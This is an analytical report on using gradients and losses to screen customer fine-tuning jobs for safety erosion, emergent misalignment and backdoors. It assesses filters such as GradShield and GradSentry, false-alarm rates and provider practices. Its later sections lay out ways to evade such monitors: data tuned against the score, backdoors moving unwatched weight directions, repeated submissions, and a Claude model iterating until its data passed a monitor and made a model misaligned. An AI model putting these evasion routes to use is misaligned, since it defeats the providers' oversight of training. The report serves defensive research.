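The result of 0.865 is impressive, because a program with a security flaw and a malicious answer about everyday life share hardly any words. But it comes from a model that is already misaligned. When a job arrives, the provider has only the original model, where the signal was close to useless. An insecure example outscored a secure one 55% of the time with Qwen and 43% with Mistral, which is worse than guessing. Even these figures may be too high, since the misaligned answers apparently still came from the fine-tuned models, and a provider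 would not have those answers yet.

A different model size would not have helped much. Among the original Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell at 32 billion.

A weak signal in each example could still add up over a whole file. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.552 means that the averages for insecure and secure code differ by about 0.19 standard deviations, while the average of 6,000 scores is accurate to about 0.013 standard deviations. A provider with a matched secure file could detect the difference. But customers don't upload one, and ordinary differences in programming language or length could shift the average by more than 0.19. With Mistral, the shift would also be in the wrong direction.

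The link between insecure code and general malice may form only during training. Similarly, in the toy model with z = w₁w₂, the gradient score is zero at the start and becomes informative once one of the weights has moved. Alternatively, secure code may have produced much of the contrast. The fine-tuned models had learned to write insecure code, so training on secure code would partly undo their fine-tuning, and its gradients might point away from misaligned answers for that reason. Repeating the test on a model made misaligned by something else, such as bad medical advice, would help separate these explanations.

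Gradients from a misaligned model can still help to explain what went wrong, and Paulo and colleagues provide better evidence for this because they retrained the models. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to a set of 44 questions were misaligned. They then used the misaligned model to score the training examples, removed a fifth of them and trained again:

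| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or a random 20% | about 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful | about 45% |
| 20% that WildGuard rated least harmful | about 47% |

WildGuard, the text classifier that did best in DATE-LM, classified all the advice as unsafe but was much worse at identifying which examples would do the most damage. In another test, where half the advice was good, WildGuard separated good from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. Gradients therefore measure something that a judgement of the text misses, although any reader could have seen that this advice was bad.

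The filter was a weak fix, because a model that gives misaligned answers 40% of the time is still unusable. Even training on only the 5% of examples with the least influence produced a misalignment rate of about 20%.

### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

The filtering test in *Follow the Gradient* is closer to a provider's situation because Reddy and colleagues computed the scores before training. They compared the gradients of examples in Tulu 3, a popular open dataset for teaching models to follow instructions, with those of 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset, SafeRLHF. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3 whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers, called the remainder SafeTulu, and trained three small models and one larger one on it.

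They then attacked each model with GCG, an automated method that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table shows how often the attack succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random fifth removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
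| Language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| He and colleagues' method | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline claim is that SafeTulu reduces the success of this attack by "up to 22%". This is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%, or 10.7 percentage points. The relative fall was 20% for the small Llama model and 14% for OLMo. It was 40% for the larger Llama model, but that is less than 5 percentage points, and removing examples at random gave a fall of 2 points.

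SafeTulu also gave the lowest success rate for a second attack, ActorBreaker, which approaches a harmful goal gradually over a conversation. The improvement over the full dataset was smaller, between 3 and 7 points. The models mostly kept their abilities in mathematics, programming and medicine. They also did not become much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so the safety improvement did not come just from refusing everything.

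This is good evidence that gradients found harmful examples in ordinary-looking data, but the comparison with the judge exaggerates their advantage. The judge, Qwen3-8B, gave each example a whole-number score from 0 to 5, and ties were broken at random to decide which examples to remove. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different parts of Tulu 3, including mathematics, code and questions about tables. Reddy and colleagues interpret the similar rates for mathematics as a sign that the judge looked only at surface content. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the examples in the seven parts had the same score, and the random tie-breaking removed about 15.5% of them. If so, the judge selected only about 5% of Tulu 3 for removal, and the other 15% was selected at random.

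A test with different amounts of filtering, on Llama-3.2-1B, fits this explanation:

| Share removed | Judge | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

When each method removed 10% of the data, the difference between them was small enough to be noise. With each method at its best setting, the gradient method was ahead by 4.7 points, less than the 8.7 points in the main comparison. It does seem to have found about twice as much data worth removing. But removing 40% cancelled the benefit, and a provider would not know the right amount in advance.

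Reddy and colleagues also did not compare SimpleLoRIF with a method based on activations. Goodfire's comparison covered about 378,000 pairs of answers. The activation probe did best overall, but the gradient method and the language-model judge did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Most of the pairs that the probe ranked highest had a crude or sexually explicit request and a "better" answer that complied with it. A reader could have spotted these pairs, so this result is weaker evidence about harm that the text does not show.

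Gradients may still be worth computing when the harm is far from the subject of the training data. On Kowal and colleagues' set of mistakes in school mathematics, the vector filter sometimes completely failed to find the harmful examples.

### The harmless-looking data that the filter removed

The gradient filter treated similar subjects very differently. It removed 7.9% of NuminaMath, a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions, but 19.4% of a set based on school arithmetic. Reddy and colleagues looked for features that were more common among the removed examples than among the rest:

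| Part of Tulu 3 | Feature | Removal rate relative to that part's average |
|---|---|---|
| NuminaMath | Error message from a failed Python run | 1.71 |
| PersonaHub | Request to write a Python function | 1.74 |
| PersonaHub | Modelling with calculus | 0.51 |
| CodeAlpaca | General discussion of software architecture | 1.75 |
| CodeAlpaca | Runnable code in the answer | 0.89 |
| Persona mathematics | Algebraic manipulation | 0.70 |

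The filter also removed more word problems solved through a series of simple sums. One possible reason is that short, direct answers teach a model to comply immediately, which would fit He and colleagues' finding that lists and arithmetic weaken refusals. But the pattern is not consistent, because the filter disproportionately removed simple programming tasks from PersonaHub but tended to keep answers with runnable code in CodeAlpaca. Length does not explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven largest parts.

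Reddy and colleagues call these patterns "suggestive rather than established", and the evidence does not yet justify treating arithmetic or failed Python runs as dangerous. A direct test, like the one He and colleagues ran for lists, would be to remove only the examples with Python errors, retrain the model and check whether it became safer. Reddy and colleagues suggest this experiment but did not run it.

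Some of the removals look like mistakes. The filter removed 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, about twice the average rate, although both datasets help teach models to handle harmful requests. One removed example printed in the paper is a plain refusal. DATE-LM had shown that methods with only harmful references tend to confuse refusals with harmful answers, and SimpleLoRIF has no safe references. The models became safer anyway, so the benefit of removing other examples must have outweighed the loss of safety data. Losing even more of that data may help explain why removing 40% of Tulu 3 worked so badly.

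The filter also removed English conversations more often than those in other languages. This is surprising because other researchers have reported that training on non-English data can weaken safety. The unsafe reference answers are in English, so part of the similarity may reflect the language rather than danger.

### Using scores from a different model

SafeTulu is evidence that scores can carry over between models. Reddy and colleagues computed every score on Qwen3-0.6B, and the filtered data improved models from two other families as well as a Llama model about 13 times as large. SQSD's rankings also carried over between Qwen and Llama. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues more broadly that data influences small and large models in consistent ways. In one experiment, the researchers used a small model's scores to select training data for a large model, then tested the large model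 on predicting words and answering questions about a text.

Scores for emergent misalignment transfer less well between models. When the misaligned Mistral model computed the gradients and the harmful answers came from the misaligned Qwen model, the AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.832. With the roles reversed, it fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code usually scored as more dangerous than insecure code. Paulo and colleagues found that influence scores from different training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and it was sometimes negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's training data with another model's scores still tended to work, but less well than using OLMo's own. Scores from models in the same family did not agree noticeably better than scores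 from models in different families.

These results are compatible if different models rank broad kinds of data similarly but individual examples differently. Tulu 3 is so varied that a rough ranking could identify many of the examples worth removing. In a file of only bad career advice, the examples differ in much subtler ways, so their ranking may depend on the model. A provider could reasonably screen large, mixed files with a small model, but it should trace the cause of a failed safety test with the model it fine-tuned.

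Combining several models may also help. Wu, Qi and colleagues' *DataShield*, a different method from the one of the same name described earlier, compares each example's activations with safe and unsafe ones in three models and averages the results. The team filtered Alpaca with it and trained four other models on what remained. On one standard set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate was 13%, compared with 41% for unfiltered data and 26% for He and colleagues' method. This method uses activations rather than gradients, but the same averaging might make gradient scores less dependent on any one model.

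## How many honest customers would be flagged, and what should follow?

Most customers of a fine-tuning service are presumably honest, so most of the jobs a monitor checks will be harmless. Even a low false positive rate could then produce more false alarms than correct ones. Some of the correct alarms will also flag customers who did not know that their data could make a model less safe.

### Ten thousand jobs

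Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs a year and 20 of them are deliberate attempts to make a model unsafe. The 20 is a guess, because no provider seems to have published a real figure. Suppose also that the monitor does as well as Egler and colleagues' auditing agent, which detected 56.2% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate. The monitor would flag about 11 of the 20 deliberate attempts and about 100 of the other 9,980 jobs, so only about one flag in ten would be correct. The table also covers two other assumed numbers of deliberate attempts.

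| Deliberate attempts (assumed) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 20 | 11 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 112 | 98 | 53% |

The provider would see about 101 flags if it faced 2 attempts and 111 if it faced 20, so it could not tell these cases apart by counting flags.

The 1% rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. A true rate of 5% would be barely compatible with that result, and would mean about 500 false flags, with one flag in 45 correct.

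A second check on the flagged jobs could remove most of the false flags. If it confirmed 80% of the deliberate attempts and only 5% of the other jobs, about nine deliberate attempts and five other jobs would remain flagged, so nearly two flags in three would be correct. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If both tend to misjudge files in Kashmiri, for example, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

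### The same customers, again and again

Microsoft said in early 2026 that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If 500 customers each ran 20 jobs a year and false alarms fell at random, about 18% of honest customers would get at least one false alarm that year. Most of them would get only one, which is annoying but probably tolerable.

But false alarms are unlikely to be spread randomly across customers. Suppose ten of the 500 customers use a kind of data that causes the monitor to wrongly flag 40% of their jobs, compared with only 0.2% of everyone else's. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, but those ten customers receive about 80 of the 100 false flags, or eight each, which makes the service nearly unusable for them.

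Text checks already flag some honest customers. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, described a job that failed because the training data contained violence, which the organisation needed in order to build a classifier. In *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, another customer reported that a file including film and television dialogue still failed Microsoft's check after a script removed some of the conversations. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, acknowledges that content filters can't distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need. It says police analysts reading threats and healthcare workers handling crisis notes are among those who might run into refusals.

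A gradient monitor would probably flag a different group of honest customers. DATE-LM showed that methods with only harmful examples as references tend to mistake refusals for harmful data, so a customer who carefully added refusals to a file could be more likely to be flagged. Customers whose files contain lists or arithmetic might be too, though in their case the flag could be correct.

### Erosion and intent

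Whether a flag counts as false depends on what the provider wants to detect. Suppose that 60 of the 100 false flags in the main example were for honest customers whose jobs did erode the model's safety. Then 71 of the 111 flagged jobs (64%) would have eroded safety, but only 11 (10%) would have been deliberate attempts to do so.

That number is invented, but erosion is probably much more common than sabotage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested publicly available models that other people had made from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct or its relatives, and combined five sets of safety tests into one score. Of seven modified models, six scored lower than Meta's safety-trained version, by 1 to 14 percentage points, and one scored 6 points higher. These are small models, and Han and Takahashi deliberately included some unsafe ones, so the proportion may not apply to a commercial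 service.

The size of the drop in a model's safety score was a poor guide to what its maker intended. One of the seven models is called "Abliterated", a term for deliberately removing a model's refusals, and its safety score was 1.9 points lower than the original's. A model apparently trained to call software functions scored 5.7 points lower. Differences this small may partly be noise, but a provider that ranked the two models by the size of the drop would have been more suspicious of the function-calling model.

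No measurement of the model can establish the customer's intent, because the same examples have the same gradients whoever uploads them. Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as the contents of the file, the customer's explanation, or a record of uploading similar files after earlier rejections. A file in a secret code is harder to explain innocently than a file of recipes that weakens refusals. Even a customer who deliberately trains a model on harmful data may have a legitimate reason. Betley and colleagues, for example, trained GPT-4o on insecure code to study how it would affect the model.

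### What providers check in 2026

OpenAI has been winding down its fine-tuning service in stages. Since July 2026, according to OpenAI, only customers who have used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days can start a job. The last customers will lose the ability to train new fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on January 6, 2027, and existing versions will stop working on January 14. Until then, OpenAI promises in *Safety checks* to check all fine-tuned models. It tells customers which of its 13 harm categories a rejected model failed.

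Microsoft will keep selling fine-tuning for OpenAI's models after OpenAI stops. Under Microsoft's schedule, existing customers can train GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and use the resulting models until October 2027. Microsoft screens the training data and also tests the finished model in simulated conversations. As Ayala complained, customers can't change the thresholds, even if they have permission to use looser content filters on a deployed model. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, so an honest customer who is flagged at least doesn't pay for the training.

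Google still sells tuning for Gemini models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes no safety screening of the customer's data or the tuned model, though Google may have checks that the guide doesn't cover. Customers can have the tuned model evaluated automatically on qualities they choose, such as fluency. The guide recommends turning reasoning off, or to its minimum, when using a tuned model for the task it was tuned on. Judging by Kaplan's results, a safety test run with reasoning on could miss problems that occur in the setting Google recommends.

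Amazon offers fine-tuning through its Bedrock service (AWS, *Model customization access and security*). It also sells Nova Forge, which gives customers access to earlier stages of training. For approved business uses, Amazon allows looser moderation of safety, sensitive content, fairness and security, but keeps fixed controls to protect children and privacy (AWS, *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings*, 2025). Thinking Machines, a start-up, sells a service in which customers write much of the training program themselves.

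None of these five companies seems to have said publicly that it screens customers' jobs using losses or gradients. Google and Microsoft show customers the training loss, but as a measure of how the tuning is going. A provider could use such signals without announcing it, and might prefer to keep them secret.

### Choosing a response

A provider can respond to erosion without deciding whether anyone intended it. One option is to filter the file with GradShield, which roughly doubles the computation for a job that fails its safety test. Filtering is suitable when a few examples cause most of the damage and the customer has little need for them. It would have been useless to Ayala, whose classifier needed the examples that caused the rejection.

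Adding safety data does not change the customer's examples, and a provider can do it for every job without accusing anyone. AWS takes this approach in Nova Forge, where customers can blend their data with Amazon's training data. AWS reports that this helps preserve the model's general skills and safety. Judging by Hu and colleagues' tests, adding safety data is a sensible precaution for honest customers but a weak defence against openly harmful files.

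Retraining at a lower learning rate can also limit the damage, as Wang and colleagues found, but the model may then learn less of the customer's task.

Han and Takahashi propose repairing the weights after training. They compute a safety direction once, by contrasting how the original safety-trained model handles different kinds of prompt, and turn it into a small weight update. The operator can add this update to any model fine-tuned from that original, without further training, and can remove it later. Across the Llama models, fine-tuning had lowered the safety score by an average of 4.9 points. The update raised it by 8.5, leaving the models somewhat safer than the original on average. General ability and the tendency to refuse harmless requests changed little.

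The average fall of 4.9 points includes a Llama model that never had the original's safety training. The other seven models fell by an average of 3.1 points, so the update seems to overcorrect for a typical fine-tune. The Qwen models' average safety had not fallen, and their main problem was refusing too many harmless requests. The update still made them safer, but with a sharper trade-off against usefulness. A provider should therefore measure unnecessary refusals before and after applying such a repair.

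If the data are sensitive but plausible, asking the customer what the model is for may be the easiest response. An honest customer can often settle the matter quickly, though the answer could be a lie. Providers could also ask in advance, using Amazon's approval process for looser moderation as a model. The approval would need to carry over to the checks on training data, which did not happen in Ayala's case.

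Refusing to release an unsafe model is reasonable whatever the customer intended, provided that the customer can appeal or try again. Closing the account is much harder to justify when nine in ten flagged jobs come from honest customers. OpenAI warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated policy violations, although the warning concerns the use of its models. If a provider counted every flag on a fine-tuning job as a violation, the ten customers with eight false flags each would lose their accounts sooner than an attacker who ran one job.

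A provider could also release a doubtful model and monitor the requests people send to it. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief about Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, similarly urges policymakers to focus on how people use models after release.

An honest customer also needs to know what to fix. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean files as unsafe without a clear explanation. Microsoft also didn't tell the customer with the film dialogue which rows were at fault. Forum complaints can't show how common such rejections are, and some of the customers may be wrong about their data. A provider could at least use per-example gradient scores to identify particular rows. But a customer who learns that a recipe has a suspicious gradient won't know how to rewrite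 it, so the provider would probably have to remove the recipe and show that the model trained without it works.

### One threshold for recipes and contracts

To get a 1% false positive rate, a provider can score many harmless jobs and set the threshold so that only 1% of the scores exceed it. This guarantees the rate only if the mixture of harmless jobs stays the same. Suppose the scores of harmless recipe files follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of harmless legal contract files follow the same curve but with an average of 1. A threshold of 2.33 would flag 1% of the recipe files and 9% of the contract files.

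Raising the threshold to 3.33 for contracts would bring their false positive rate down to 1% as well. But if harmful contract files scored 3 on average, with the same spread, detection would fall from 75% to 37%. The provider would also need enough past contract jobs to set the threshold reliably. With only 100, the 1% threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. GradShield avoids some of these problems by setting a threshold within each file, but this only identifies unusual examples in the file, not whether the whole file is dangerous.

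Testing for many kinds of harm also raises the false positive rate. If a harmless model had a 1% chance of wrongly failing each of OpenAI's 13 categories, and the errors were independent, it would have a 12% chance of failing at least one. Keeping the overall rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.08% in each category.

Changing a check can cause problems for a customer who has changed nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, an OpenAI customer reported that a dataset that had once produced a passing model later produced a failing one with the same settings and random seed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent the problem. A provider could catch some of these errors by rerunning a fixed set of harmless jobs before introducing a new version of a check.

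### Confidential files

Customers may upload medical notes, legal correspondence or trade secrets, so they have good reasons to limit who reads a flagged file. Microsoft runs its evaluations in a private workspace for each customer and records only whether the model is deployable, without storing the training data as part of the evaluation. This protects customers but makes errors harder to investigate, because the verdict doesn't show how close the model came to passing or which examples were responsible.

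It also makes it harder to test a gradient monitor on past jobs. In *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, Google promises not to train any AI model on customers' data without permission, so fitting a probe to customers' files would presumably need their consent. Bedrock reads training data from the customer's own storage, through a role that the customer grants, so a later investigation might also depend on the customer's cooperation.

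Automatic scoring is more private than human review because a program can compute the score and discard the text without anyone reading it. The gradients may reveal parts of the text they were computed from, so the provider should discard them too or protect them as carefully as the file. An auditing agent that copies suspicious examples into a report exposes much more of the text than a score does.

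Someone may still have to read the examples before the provider takes serious action. For ordinary use of the Gemini API, Google's *Abuse monitoring* allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts and answers, and Google may then contact the customer. Google Cloud exempts customers with a master agreement from human review by default in at least some of its abuse monitoring. A similar arrangement for training files could let a customer either show a reviewer a few flagged rows or accept the automatic verdict.

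### When the customer runs the training loop

Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025. The service gives customers control of the training loop, the program that decides what data to use at each step and when to update the weights. The loop runs on the customer's computer and sends data to the company, which does the heavy computation on its own machines.

The provider can still record every loss and gradient in such a service, but it may never receive a complete file to screen before training, and the job has no fixed end. GradShield filters the file and starts training again, which would need the customer's help here. The provider could instead keep a running total of gradient scores and do its safety tests whenever the customer saves a model or begins to use it.

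Text is also a poorer guide to what the model will learn when the customer can control how the model learns from it. In preference training, the same pair of answers pushes the model in opposite directions depending on which one the customer marks as better. The gradient reflects that choice, but a classifier that reads only the two answers would give the same result either way. This is a fairly strong argument for using gradients, and it matters more as services offer more kinds of training.

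In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests and a way of grading answers, and the model writes the answers during training. Microsoft made this generally available for GPT-5 in May 2026, with restricted access. Before a job starts, the provider has no answers to screen or compute gradients on. It can examine the grading rules and decide whom to admit, but it can collect the rest of the evidence only during the run.

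Nova Forge lets customers start from early checkpoints, which may come before much of the safety training. Most of the scores described so far measure how fast a model is losing its refusals, so they would be of little use for a model that rarely refuses to begin with. Testing the finished model would still work.

If customers can download the finished weights, the provider can't monitor their requests. It also can't enforce a repair like Han and Takahashi's, because anyone with the weights can remove it. The provider would have to decide before the download whether the model is safe enough, and couldn't correct a mistake afterwards.

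## What happens when data is built to evade the monitor?

Most of the harmful files in the experiments so far were not built to evade a gradient monitor. Qi and colleagues kept toxic words out of their conversations about obedience, and nobody chose insecure code or Alpaca for its gradients. A customer who knows that the provider computes gradients could choose data to evade the monitor, which might then catch far less of it than the detection rates on ordinary files suggest.

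How far they fall depends on what the monitor takes for granted. A typical gradient monitor makes four assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The reference set covers the harm | Harmful examples get ordinary scores |
| The safety test can bring out the harm | An unsafe model passes, and the provider has no reason to look further |
| The effects of examples add up | Every example gets a low score, but the file as a whole does damage |
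| The customer can't tune data against the score | Detection rates from earlier files no longer apply |

Honest customers can break most of these assumptions by accident. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of harmful references and tested only for a general loss of safety, not for specific faults such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their filter might therefore give a low score to a file that teaches sycophancy. The provider could add references for sycophancy, but only after someone had noticed the problem.

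Effects that aren't additive, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments, are less serious if the safety test is good, because the test measures the combined result. But GradShield has no backup if the test misses bad behaviour that a model hides, so that model goes to the customer unscored.

Tuning data to evade a monitor makes every other weakness of the monitor worse. If a monitor misses 2% of harmful files, a customer who knows nothing about it gets a harmful file through 2% of the time, but a customer who can find out which harmful files pass will submit one of those.

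### What defenders have tried

GradShield's harm score measures how an example shifts the model between two opening words, "I" and "Sure", so it might miss harmful answers that don't have a typical opening. Hu and colleagues tested this by giving every harmful example in the file a different opening. Fine-tuning on the file produced an attack success rate of 100% without a defence and 7% with GradShield, compared with 1% with GradShield on the original wording. The model did as well on the customer's task with filtering as without it.

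The filter still worked on the reworded examples because its score depends on the model's answer to the provider's own harmful request, not on the wording of the customer's example. Hu and colleagues found that training on the reworded examples still made "Sure" much more likely in that answer. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one change, which the filter's designers chose.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the provider's safety test is a "gold standard". They exclude backdoors, which stay hidden until a request contains the trigger, and training data written in a code. Both kinds of attack could get around the test.

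Scoring every job, including those that pass the test, would take about one extra epoch of computation per job and might not solve the problem. Suppose a toy model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, that start at zero. Its answer to a plain harmful request depends on w₁, and its answer to the same request with a trigger depends on w₁ + w₂. Training that raises w₂ to 2 and leaves w₁ at zero increases the probability of an unsafe "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.88 when the trigger is present and leaves it at 0.5 otherwise. The harm score uses the plain request, for which the gradient of safety is (−1, 0), so every example that moves only w₂ scores zero. Training on a real model would rarely separate the two cases so neatly, so some signal might remain.

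Gradients can help to find backdoors without a reference set. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, look at the shape of each example's gradient in the model's output layer, the last matrix before the token probabilities. They break this gradient into independent directions and measure the strength of the 16 strongest. If pⱼ is the share of direction j in their total strength, the score is

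H = −(Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

The score is 0 when one direction has all the strength and 1 when all 16 are equally strong. For example, if there were only four directions and the formula used log 4, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 would score 0.12, while shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would score 0.92. Backdoor examples tended to score high. Zhao, Xu and colleagues think this is because each one has to teach both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the hidden response.

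They tested the filter on Llama-2-7B with four question-and-answer datasets and four kinds of backdoor. It caught every backdoor example in all 16 combinations and reduced the share of triggered requests that produced the planted response from between 50% and 99.5% to zero. However, the planted response was the same text every time, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would find backdoors with more varied effects. Reddy and colleagues make a similar point about emergent misalignment, which usually has neither a trigger nor a fixed response for such a filter to find.

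The filter also removes some harmless data. On files without any backdoor, it removed 2.8% of the examples on average and 10.6% in the worst of the four datasets.

Unlike most research on gradient monitors, this study tested its filter against an attacker who knows how the filter works and how it sets its threshold. The researchers altered the backdoor examples in ways they expected would make the gradients look more normal. Without the filter, training on the altered data still produced the planted response 66% to nearly 100% of the time, but the filter again caught every backdoor example.

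Zhao, Xu and colleagues conclude at one point that the gradient pattern is intrinsic to backdoors, so any change that hides it would also disable the backdoor. That goes well beyond their evidence. Elsewhere they limit their claim to the changes they tried, and call the test "not exhaustive" because they did not optimise the data directly against the score.

Repeated attempts can make evasion much more likely. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude model a training-data monitor to practise against. After enough attempts, the Claude model wrote data that passed the monitor and made a small research model misaligned.

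### Does a harmful job have to leave a trail?

There is a hopeful argument that no customer can evade a gradient monitor completely. The change in the weights over a job is the sum of the changes at each step. If Δₜ is the change at step t and d is a harmful direction of length 1, then

(θ_T − θ₀) · d = Σₜ Δₜ · d

where θ₀ and θ_T are the weights before and after the job. A model that ends far along the harmful direction must have moved there during the run, whatever the order of the data and however innocent each example looked. This is simple arithmetic, so it holds for any optimiser and any batch size.

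The movement at each step can still be tiny. A job of 6,250 steps, about the length of the Dolly run in which Qwen3-8B's safety collapsed, would reach a projection of 6 by moving an average of slightly under 0.001 per step. An alarm on single steps might miss this, but a running total would catch it. The provider can find the total movement without recording gradients by subtracting the original weights from the final ones.

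A similar result holds for losses. Garima and colleagues prove that if each step uses one example, the effects of all the training examples on a fixed test answer add up exactly to the total fall in that answer's loss. In job A, the loss on the unsafe "Sure" fell from 0.69 to 0.40 in three steps of 0.14, 0.09 and 0.06. With larger batches, there is no single correct way to divide a step's effect among its examples, but the total for the job is still exact. Garima and colleagues call this ideal version impractical because someone has to choose the test answer before training. That is less of a problem for a provider, which can write its list of harmful answers in advance.

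The provider therefore gets a real guarantee, but only for the directions and answers it has chosen to measure.

Data may teach the same behaviour by moving the weights in directions the provider isn't watching. If a LoRA trains 262,000 numbers for one matrix, the weights can move in 262,000 independent directions, and a provider watching ten harmful ones would leave 261,990 unwatched. Most of these probably have little to do with safety, but the evidence is mixed on how many separate directions lead to harm. Reddy and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which different emergently misaligned models converged on a shared internal representation of misalignment. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no general misalignment direction that transferred from one such model to another. If ordinary bad data can cause misalignment in several ways,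 a provider shouldn't expect deliberately designed data to cause it in the way the provider is watching for.

The provider can't solve this by treating every small movement in a harmful direction as suspicious, because that would probably flag many customers whose models were just learning mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions in which different kinds of training move the weights, and found that harmful training overlapped most with training on mathematics problems. They had expected it to overlap most with the reverse of safety training, because both make a model less safe.

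Measuring losses avoids part of this difficulty. If an unsafe answer on the provider's list becomes more likely, its loss falls, whichever weights moved. This guarantee doesn't cover harmful behaviour that isn't on the list. In the backdoor example above, the loss on the plain request never changes, so a safety test made up of plain requests would not detect the backdoor.

Results from Li, Dai and colleagues suggest which questions to add. They measured how far each test question was from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the centre drew more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and maliciousness. A provider could compute these distances before training and write test questions close to the customer's data. Similarly, Egler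 and colleagues' auditing agent caught many more harmful jobs when it could adapt the safety test to the file. But a question about the right subject would still miss a backdoor if it didn't contain the trigger.

### Secrecy, repeated attempts and several signals

A provider might hope to stop attackers from tuning their data to evade its score by keeping the score secret, and publishing a score does carry some risk. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* warns that malicious actors could use its score, SQSD, to select the data that most damages a model's safety. But that data would also stand out to any provider that computed the same score, so the immediate danger is greater for providers that compute no score.

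Secrecy probably protects the score itself less than one would expect. SQSD's rankings carried over between Llama and Qwen models, so keeping a model's weights private does not make its scores unpredictable. Changing the provider's harmful request from month to month wouldn't hide much either, because GradShield's scores barely depend on which request it uses. Keeping the thresholds and the choice of checks secret may be more useful, because a provider can change these easily, but an honest customer then gets a less helpful explanation when a job fails.

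Limits on repeated submissions address the problem more directly. If a harmful file has a 10% chance of passing and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one passes is 41% after five attempts and 88% after 20. A customer who learns from each rejection would have better odds. The limit should apply to the whole organisation and count similar files together, including edited versions.

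Honest customers resubmit files too, so reaching the limit should lead to a human review, not an automatic ban. Microsoft's policy of not charging for rejected jobs is fair to these customers, but it also makes repeated attempts to evade the monitor cheap. One compromise would be to waive the charge for only the first few rejections.

Combining several signals makes evasion harder if they fail in different circumstances. Suppose that two checks each catch 80% of harmful jobs and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent:

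| Rule | Harmful jobs caught | Harmless jobs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80% | 1% |
| Flag if either check objects | 96% | 2% |
| Flag only if both object | 64% | 0.01% |

Raising an alarm only when both checks flag a job almost eliminates false alarms, which makes this rule attractive for ordinary jobs. But a customer trying to evade the monitor then needs to get past only one check. If one flag is enough to raise an alarm, the customer has to get past both checks with data that still does harm. A provider could investigate further when either check flags a job and reserve serious penalties for cases with more evidence.

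The assumption in this table that the checks' errors are independent is also optimistic. Errors that are unrelated on ordinary files could be closely related on files that someone selected for passing both checks. Two gradient scores that use the same harmful references would be especially likely to fail together. A text classifier, a gradient score and a safety test adapted to the customer's file would be less likely to do so, because they have less in common.

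Monitoring requests after release can provide evidence of a backdoor that stayed hidden throughout training and testing, because someone eventually has to trigger the backdoor to use it. Youstra and colleagues designed their probe for use after release.

### What a fair test would measure

None of the gradient filters for safety erosion seems to have been tested thoroughly against a customer who adapts to it. The testers should be people who didn't design the monitor and have a reason to want it to fail, and they should work on research models that nobody will deploy. Their access should vary, from knowing everything about the monitor to seeing only whether a job passes, as a real customer might. If the monitor holds up only against testers who know little about it, it depends on secrecy, and the provider should know that before relying on it.

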